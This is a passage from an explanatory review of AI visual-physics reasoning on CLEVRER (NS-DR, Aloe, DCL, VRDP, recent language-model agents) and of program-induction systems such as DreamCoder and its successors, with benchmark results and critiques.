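Yi and colleagues call NS-DR an "oracle model" because it trains on information that real videos don't come with: object outlines and attributes for 4,000 frames, and programs for 1,000 questions. For multiple-choice questions, the parser also needed programs for 4,000 options. Yi and colleagues attribute the low counterfactual score to drift in long predictions, which happens because small errors in each predicted frame carry over into the next.

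### Aloe: no programs and no labels

The strongest challenge came from Aloe, a DeepMind model that has no program executor and learns only from videos, questions and correct answers (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020, *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*).

Aloe first uses MONet, a network that learns to divide images into objects without labels. MONet turns each of 25 frames into eight vectors, roughly one per object. Aloe joins these 200 vectors and the words of the question into one sequence and feeds it to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer can then relate any object in any frame to any other object or word. The researchers also train Aloe to fill in objects they have hidden, which encourages it to learn how objects move.

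It scored 94.0% on descriptive, 96.0% on explanatory, 87.5% on predictive and 75.6% on counterfactual questions, well ahead of NS-DR on all four. Ding, Hill and colleagues then changed one component at a time to find out what mattered:

| Version of Aloe | Counterfactual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.6% |
| No hidden objects to fill in | 68.7% |
| Attention between whole frames instead of objects across frames | 55.1% |
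| ResNet image features instead of objects | 32.4% |
| Plain network layers instead of attention | 9.9% |

The drop to 32.4% supports half of Yi and colleagues' diagnosis, since Aloe, like NS-DR, needs an object-based representation. But Aloe can learn enough about motion and logic without a separate physics predictor or programs.

Ding, Hill and colleagues also argue that hand-built modules are brittle. In CATER, another video test, a model must work out where an object is after other objects have hidden it and moved around. Using NS-DR on CATER would mean replacing its collision rules with rules about hiding, then changing the vision system to match. Aloe handled CATER with the same design. It also handled ACRE, a test of working out which objects switch on a machine, where it scored 94% against 67% for the best neuro-symbolic system. The researchers concede that neuro-symbolic systems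 are easier to interpret and that Aloe had been tested only on synthetic data.

They also found a weakness in CLEVRER. About 47% of its counterfactual questions remove an object that never hit anything, so the removal makes no difference. About 45% of the rest have the same answers as for the original video. A system with perfect vision could therefore ignore the word "without" and still get about 71% right (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.45). This makes Aloe's 75.6% less impressive. But Aloe also scored 59.8% on the remaining questions, where the removal does change the answer, so it had learned something about what a removal changes.

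By the same figures, NS-DR's 42.2% is far below what a model could score by simply describing the video. Rerunning a whole scene without one object introduces errors even when removing that object changes nothing. In *Think before You Simulate*, Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this by reasoning symbolically before the simulation as well as after it. Their system uses the causal graph to work out which objects the removal could affect and from what moment, and keeps the observed motion for everything else. In one example, removing a blue object affects a green one from frame 55, but doesn't affect a collision between a purple and a cyan object at frame 100. A full rerun missed that collision because of drift, and the new method kept it. With this and other improvements, Ishay and colleagues reported the best results on CLEVRER at the time. NS-DR therefore scored low partly because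 it used its symbolic part too little.

### DCL and VRDP: fewer labels, better physics

Tenenbaum's collaborators were working on both of NS-DR's weaknesses at about the same time as Aloe was developed. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Dynamic Concept Learner (DCL). Like NS-CL, DCL learns words from questions and answers, but it also learns words such as "moving" and "collision". It needs no labels for attributes or events, though it still needs a pretrained object detector and 1,000 questions paired with programs.

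DCL scored 90.7% on descriptive questions, 82.8% on explanatory, 82.0% on predictive and 46.5% on counterfactual. When Chen and colleagues added the attribute and event labels back, each score changed by less than one percentage point, so most of NS-DR's labelling had been unnecessary. DCL also recognized collisions with 96.9% accuracy, so its low counterfactual score probably comes from errors in predicting motion, for which it used the same kind of network as NS-DR.

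VRDP (Visual Reasoning with Differentiable Physics) replaces that network with an explicit physics engine. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*, wrote the laws of motion by hand and left the system to find the numbers, such as each object's speed, mass and bounciness. When object 1 hits object 2, for example, its velocity along the line of impact changes by:

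Δv₁ = −(1 + r₁r₂) × m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × (v₁ − v₂)

Here m is mass and r is restitution, or bounciness. If object 1 moves at 1 metre per second towards a stationary object twice as heavy, and r₁r₂ is 0.5, object 1's velocity changes by −1.5 × 2/3 × 1 = −1 metre per second, so it stops. By the same rule, object 2 moves off at 0.5 metres per second.

The engine is differentiable, so VRDP can adjust these numbers step by step until the simulated paths match the ones in the video. When the researchers fitted everything at once, the counterfactual score was 49.6%. It rose to 84.3% when they first fitted the starting velocities, using only frames before a collision, and then fitted mass and bounciness on longer and longer stretches of video.

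A fair comparison with Aloe has to account for labels, because all versions of VRDP, like DCL, use 1,000 labelled programs to learn to parse questions.

| System | Labels besides answers | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | Objects, attributes, events, programs | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| DCL | Objects, programs | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
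| Aloe | None | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| VRDP, unsupervised vision | Programs | 89.8 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| VRDP, trained detector | Objects, programs | 91.5 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 |
| VRDP, full labels | Objects, attributes, programs | 93.4 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 84.3 |

With a trained detector, VRDP regains the lead on predictive and counterfactual questions, while Aloe stays ahead on descriptive and explanatory ones. Without a trained detector, VRDP ties with Aloe on counterfactual questions and trails it on the other three kinds. Ding, Chen and colleagues write that this version still beats earlier methods on predictive questions, but in their table it scores 83.8% and Aloe scores 87.5%.

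The case for explicit physics is stronger when data is scarce. Ding, Chen and colleagues report that VRDP needs only 20% of the training data to match what other systems achieve with 80%. They also added questions about what would have happened if an object had been much heavier. After 25 training videos, VRDP answered 75.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 26.7% for Aloe. VRDP can multiply the object's mass by five and run the simulation again, whereas Aloe has no separate number for mass. People built in this advantage by giving the engine a mass variable. VRDP also can't estimate the mass of an object that never hits anything, so it uses a default value.

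### Results from 2025 and 2026

General-purpose models still find CLEVRER difficult without special training. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, tested several on 1,000 validation videos, leaving out the descriptive questions. GPT-5.5 scored 67.2% overall and 51.3% on counterfactual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.5% and 25.4%. GPT-5.5 received only eight still frames from each video, so it may have missed some collisions. The best models would probably score higher now, because OpenAI and Google have both released stronger ones since these results from September 2026.

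Zeng and colleagues also gave a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, a physics simulator and vision tools. Their agent builds a simulated copy of the scene, adjusts it until it matches the video, and then experiments on it, for instance by removing an object. This raised the overall score from 34.3% to 80.8% and the counterfactual score from 16.6% to 75.2%, with no training on CLEVRER. On a smaller set of 100 scenes, they tested which part of the system helped:

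| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video only | 35.4% |
| Video plus object outlines, tracks and geometry | 42.1% |
| A simulated scene, built and run once | 75.4% |
| A simulated scene it could revise and test repeatedly | 82.3% |

Most of the gain came from running a simulation, and little from seeing the objects better, which is good evidence for Tenenbaum's side of the dispute. The same agent also handles cloth and fluids, which weakens the complaint about brittleness, although people still had to write the simulator.

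Networks without a simulator can do well if they train on CLEVRER. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) hide an object's whole path except its first position, so that their network has to infer the path from the other objects. They then train Aloe to answer the questions from the network's predictions. On the validation set, the counterfactual score rose from 47.7% without hiding to 68.8% with it. The benefit depends on the network that first finds the objects. With a different one, the best score was 60.2%, and hiding four objects lowered the score. Explicit reasoning steps don't help by themselves if nothing executes them. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) found that a small video-language model trained to answer directly got 90.6% of single judgements right, while a version trained to write out its reasoning in a mix of styles got 73.9%.

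Some of what models learn from such training has little to do with the videos. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy on 105 counterfactual questions from 37.1% to 41.9%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. With no video, the model's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.6%. It may have learned the answer format, or which answers are common.

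CLEVRER is also a narrow test. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 benchmarks and found that only CLEVRER covered all four kinds of question, but its only physical concept is collision. ComPhy, a later benchmark, adds attraction and repulsion, and properties such as charge that show only when objects interact. *DMC-CF* (2026) combines several "what if" assumptions in one question, and the best closed models get only about half of its hardest set right.

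ContPhy, which Tenenbaum co-authored, covers materials such as fluids and cloth rather than solid blocks. Here the simulator's advantage nearly disappears. Zeng and colleagues' agent scored 70.6% overall against 67.0% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did better on counterfactual questions, 69.5% to 63.0%.

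## DreamCoder: learning a programming language while solving problems

DreamCoder builds up its own programming language, whereas NS-CL and NS-DR run programs in languages that people wrote for them. It starts with some basic functions and a set of problems, searches for programs that solve them, and turns useful parts of the solutions into new functions. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) described the system in a preprint, *DreamCoder*, with Tenenbaum as last author. The revised *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at PLDI, a programming languages conference, makes stricter comparisons that weaken a few of the preprint's claims.

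### The search problem

*Program induction* means working out a program from examples of what it should do. For example, a program that turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T." by printing the initials would also turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", but a program that always prints "A.T." fits the first example equally well. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, point out that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so a system needs a way to choose among them. DreamCoder favors programs that are short when written in its current language.

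The number of candidate programs grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions worth trying at each step. With 20 functions and a solution ten calls long, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, candidates. Adding five well-chosen functions might shorten the solution to three calls, which leaves 25³ = 15,625 candidates. Ellis and colleagues ran a plain search as a baseline, which tested up to 400 million programs in 24 hours. At that speed, testing 10¹³ candidates would take about 70 years, and testing 15,625 would take about three seconds.

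New functions make solutions shorter but add options at each step. To offset this, a neural network called the *recognition model* uses the examples to predict which functions are likely to help. If it narrowed the 25 functions to five at each step, only 125 candidates would remain.

### The wake-sleep cycle

DreamCoder's training adapts the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and colleagues published in 1995. They used it to train the Helmholtz machine, which has two networks. The generative network produces data from hidden causes, and the recognition network infers the causes from the data. In the wake phase, the recognition network interprets real data and the generative network learns from those interpretations. In the sleep phase, the generative network generates data with known causes, and the recognition network learns to infer those causes. Picture's training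 on imaginary faces uses the same idea.

In DreamCoder, the hidden cause is a program, and sleep has two phases. With x for a task, ρ for a program and L for the library of functions, each cycle goes like this:

1. **Wake.** For each task, the system searches for the program that maximizes P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L). This is likelihood times prior, as in inverse graphics. When examples define the task, the likelihood is 1 if the program reproduces all of them and 0 otherwise. The prior shrinks with every function call, so short programs win. The system tries programs in the order the recognition model suggests and keeps up to five solutions per task.
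2. **Abstraction.** The system looks for the library that maximizes P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L). The symbol ∏ₓ means multiplying over all tasks, and the maximum is over every way of rewriting a task's solution. In effect, this minimizes the length of the library plus the length of the rewritten solutions. P(L) penalizes long functions, so copying every solution into the library doesn't pay.
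3. **Dreaming.** The recognition model Q trains until Q(ρ | x) ≈ P(ρ | x, L). Half of its practice tasks are ones the system has already solved, and the other half come from random programs written with the library.

The 2021 version also gives each function an adjustable probability and adds up the stored solutions to a task instead of using only the best one.

### How DreamCoder finds the function map

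Suppose that one task is to double each element of a list, and another is to subtract one from each. With only basic functions, both solutions have to work through the list step by step:

- **Double:** if the list is empty, stop; otherwise, add the first element to itself and repeat with the rest.
- **Subtract:** if the list is empty, stop; otherwise, take one from the first element and repeat with the rest.

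The two programs differ only in the middle, so they share no large, unbroken piece of code. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each one as a general procedure with a gap, f, and the code that fills the gap. Both now contain the same procedure, which applies f to the first element of the list and repeats with the rest. This procedure is map, a standard function in many languages. The programs shrink to map(z → z + z) and map(z → z − 1).

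In DreamCoder's own notation, the original programs contain 14 and 13 symbols, counting each function name, variable and constant as one symbol. The definition of map has 12, and the shortened programs have four each, so the total falls from 27 to 20. Every further task that changes each element of a list adds to the saving.

This example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which makes the right one hard to find. DreamCoder avoids listing them all by storing shared parts once. In 5 + 5, for example, each 5 can stay as it is or become a variable, which gives four versions. DreamCoder stores these as a single expression with a two-way choice in each position. With 47 independent choices like this, 94 branches would cover more than 10¹⁴ programs. The real structure is more complicated and has about a million nodes. A computer can build it in minutes and pick out the shortest version directly,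 whereas listing every version would take centuries. The structure still grows exponentially with the number of rewriting steps, so Ellis and colleagues normally allow only three.

### Practice on invented tasks

DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 training tasks, too few to train a large neural network. It can generate any number of extra tasks by writing random programs with its library, running them, and treating each result as a new task. These "dreams" improve along with the library. In the drawing tests, they were mostly single line segments at first and became intricate patterns after 20 cycles.

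The classic algorithm trains the network to recover the random program. DreamCoder instead searches for the most probable program that solves the invented task and trains the network to predict that one. If the random program was 1 + (1 + 0), the network learns to answer 1 + 1. In a small test, networks trained the classic way added a zero in about a third of their programs, compared with 2.5% for DreamCoder's network.

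The network runs only once per task. It outputs a table of how probable each function is as an input to each other function, and the search then uses this table. This is less flexible than running a network on the whole program before each step, but much faster.

### Results

List sorting is the clearest example of new functions building on old ones. DreamCoder first learned filter, which picks out the elements of a list that meet a condition. It used filter to find the largest element, then used both functions to find the nth largest, and finally sorted a list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. After six cycles, it found this sorting program, which has five function calls, in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the starting functions, and brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

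Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition within ten minutes; after learning, it solved 79.6%. With the competition's allowance of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3% (91 problems), and CVC4, the best entrant, solved 82.4% (89 problems), so the two systems were about equal. DreamCoder's task was harder in one respect, because the competition supplied a hand-made set of functions for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them. These figures come from the preprint and do not appear in the main text of the 2021 version.

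Two other tests required programs that draw pictures with a simulated pen (LOGO graphics) or build towers from blocks. DreamCoder solved nearly all the held-out tasks. The preprint reported that no alternative solved more than 60%, but it left out EC2, the group's own 2018 system. When Ellis and colleagues added EC2 in 2021, with a faster training schedule borrowed from DreamCoder, they found that DreamCoder made only "modest gains" over it on these tasks. The only systems that still solved no more than 60% were versions of DreamCoder without library learning or without the recognition model. Combining a library with a network clearly helps, but EC2 already had much of that benefit.

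For physics, DreamCoder received numerical data from 60 laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and general list functions such as map. It built vector operations and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for Newton's gravitation and Coulomb's electrostatic force. The preprint's figure of 93% is the best of five runs, which averaged 84.3%. EC2 averaged 81.1% over three runs, with a best of 86.6%.

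The last experiment started with a few functions from the 1959 version of the language Lisp, plus the ability to define recursive functions. From 20 introductory programming exercises, DreamCoder rediscovered *fold*, which combines a list into one result, and *unfold*, which builds a list from a starting value. It then defined its other recursive functions, including *map*, from those two. This took about five days on 64 processors. EC2 found neither *fold* nor *unfold* and couldn't solve the hardest exercises. Ellis and colleagues switched off the recognition model here because 20 tasks were too few to train it, so the result came from the rewriting method rather than from combining neural and symbolic learning.

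### How much knowledge to build in

DreamCoder needs less hand-written knowledge than NS-CL, which has a fixed set of 13 operations, but people still picked its starting functions, which for the list problems included tests for prime and square numbers. They also designed a different recognition network for each kind of data and chose tasks that ranged from easy to hard. Without easy tasks, the system finds no first solutions to learn from. The tasks were much cleaner than most real-world data, and training typically took a day on 20 to 100 processors.

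Ellis and colleagues consider learning everything from scratch "unlikely to be our best route to AI", because it requires enormous amounts of either data or computing. DreamCoder itself needed a year of processor time to rediscover fold and unfold. They also argue that children start with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and space. They suggest giving future systems even richer starting points, such as physics simulators or the standard libraries of programming languages.

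This is a reasonable defence of building things in, but it leaves open who decides what to build in for a new domain. Building things in also makes DreamCoder's results harder to interpret, because well-chosen starting functions can account for much of its success. The physics and Lisp experiments best address this concern. The 2021 version is more cautious and calls the full problem of constructing a language, including its data types and design patterns, a "major open challenge".

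### From library learning to language models

Later systems sped up DreamCoder's steps. *VeriBase* (2026) describes two of them, Stitch and LILO. Stitch finds shared code without first generating all those rewritings. In LILO, a language model helps write the solutions, Stitch compresses them, and the system documents the resulting functions. DreamProver applies the wake-sleep cycle to mathematics, with a library of lemmas that help prove further theorems. Researchers have also used DreamCoder as a theory of human learning. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which this kind of library learning explained some of how people reuse abstractions, but only together with other influences, such as a preference for efficient movements.

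Since then, language models have taken over much of the programming. Ellis's group at Cornell uses them to write *world models*, programs that predict what will happen next in an environment. The group's earlier WorldCoder wrote one large program for this. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system multiplies their predictions together:

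P(next state) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the prediction of program i, and θᵢ is a weight learned from data. Suppose one program gives death a probability of 0.9, and no other program predicts whether it will happen. With a weight of 1 the combined prediction stays at 0.9, with 0.5 it falls to 0.75, and with 0 the program has no influence. The system handles the language model's mistakes by deleting programs whose weights fall too low.

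The researchers tested PoE-World on two Atari games, with a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent collected the key and scored 100 points, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had scored none after 20 million steps. In Pong, the agent lost by about 12 points on average and WorldCoder lost by 17, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps. PoE-World also relies on an object detector that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

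Tenenbaum's recent work adds reusable abstractions for planning. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) introduces TheoryCoder-2, in which a language model writes abstract actions, such as opening a door, along with the conditions each requires and its effects. The language model also writes a detailed world model in Python. A conventional planner arranges the abstract actions, and a search through the Python model finds the individual moves for each. When the Python model's predictions are wrong, the language model revises the code.

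Reuse greatly reduced the amount of text the language model had to process. Learning to unlock a door took about 33,000 *tokens*, the units in which this text is counted. Three harder levels that combined unlocking with picking things up then took only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens each, compared with about 45,000 when the system started afresh and 120,000 for WorldCoder. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three, and no system solved the other. On easy levels, though, asking a language model for the moves directly used fewer tokens. The system needs a text description of every object, and small changes to the description can break it. It handled doors correctly when "open" was a property of a door, but made errors when open and closed doors were separate types of object.

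### What language models replaced

Language models have largely replaced DreamCoder's blind search. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduced people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A language model proposed edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the person's answer. This method reproduced 52.5% of the wrong answers on the training puzzles, compared with 25.8% for trying all 16 million possible single-line edits. The language model had an advantage because it could change several lines at once, but it needed only 15 attempts per answer to reproduce 89% of the answers that the exhaustive search had reproduced.

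Pretraining on code also replaces much of the hand-chosen starting library. Chan and Cotterell use a language model as the prior over Python programs, much as DreamCoder uses its library in the wake phase. Their system then asks the user for the correct output on the input that best separates the remaining candidates. If the right program and its equivalents have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each answer supplies at least one bit of information, the system needs at most nine questions. The method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model agent working alone. But if the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong program than to the right one, and no question rules it out, the system returns the wrong program.

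The new systems therefore still test programs against data, as DreamCoder did, and the choice of test affects what they learn. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to repair a world model after failed predictions, and accepts a repair only if it improves predictions on separate validation data. Its best version succeeded in an average of 76.4% of tasks across seven text environments, without calling a language model to make its predictions. Adding a memory for exact wording made the predicted text more accurate but led to worse decisions.

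The strongest models may no longer need anyone to impose such tests. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared agents on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to discover the rules. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, agents that had to write a world model, simplify it and check it against past observations always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, an agent that kept its theory of the game in plain text also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. That agent could still write and run code, and the result may not carry over to new games because these were public before the model came out. The benchmark's designers treat the public games as an easier demonstration set and keep private ones to test whether an agent generalizes.

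*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), which Ellis co-authored, uses language models to compress collections of programs into shared libraries, and reports that coding agents did poorly at this kind of reorganization. It also questions DreamCoder's assumption that the functions that shorten existing programs the most are the ones future programs will need.
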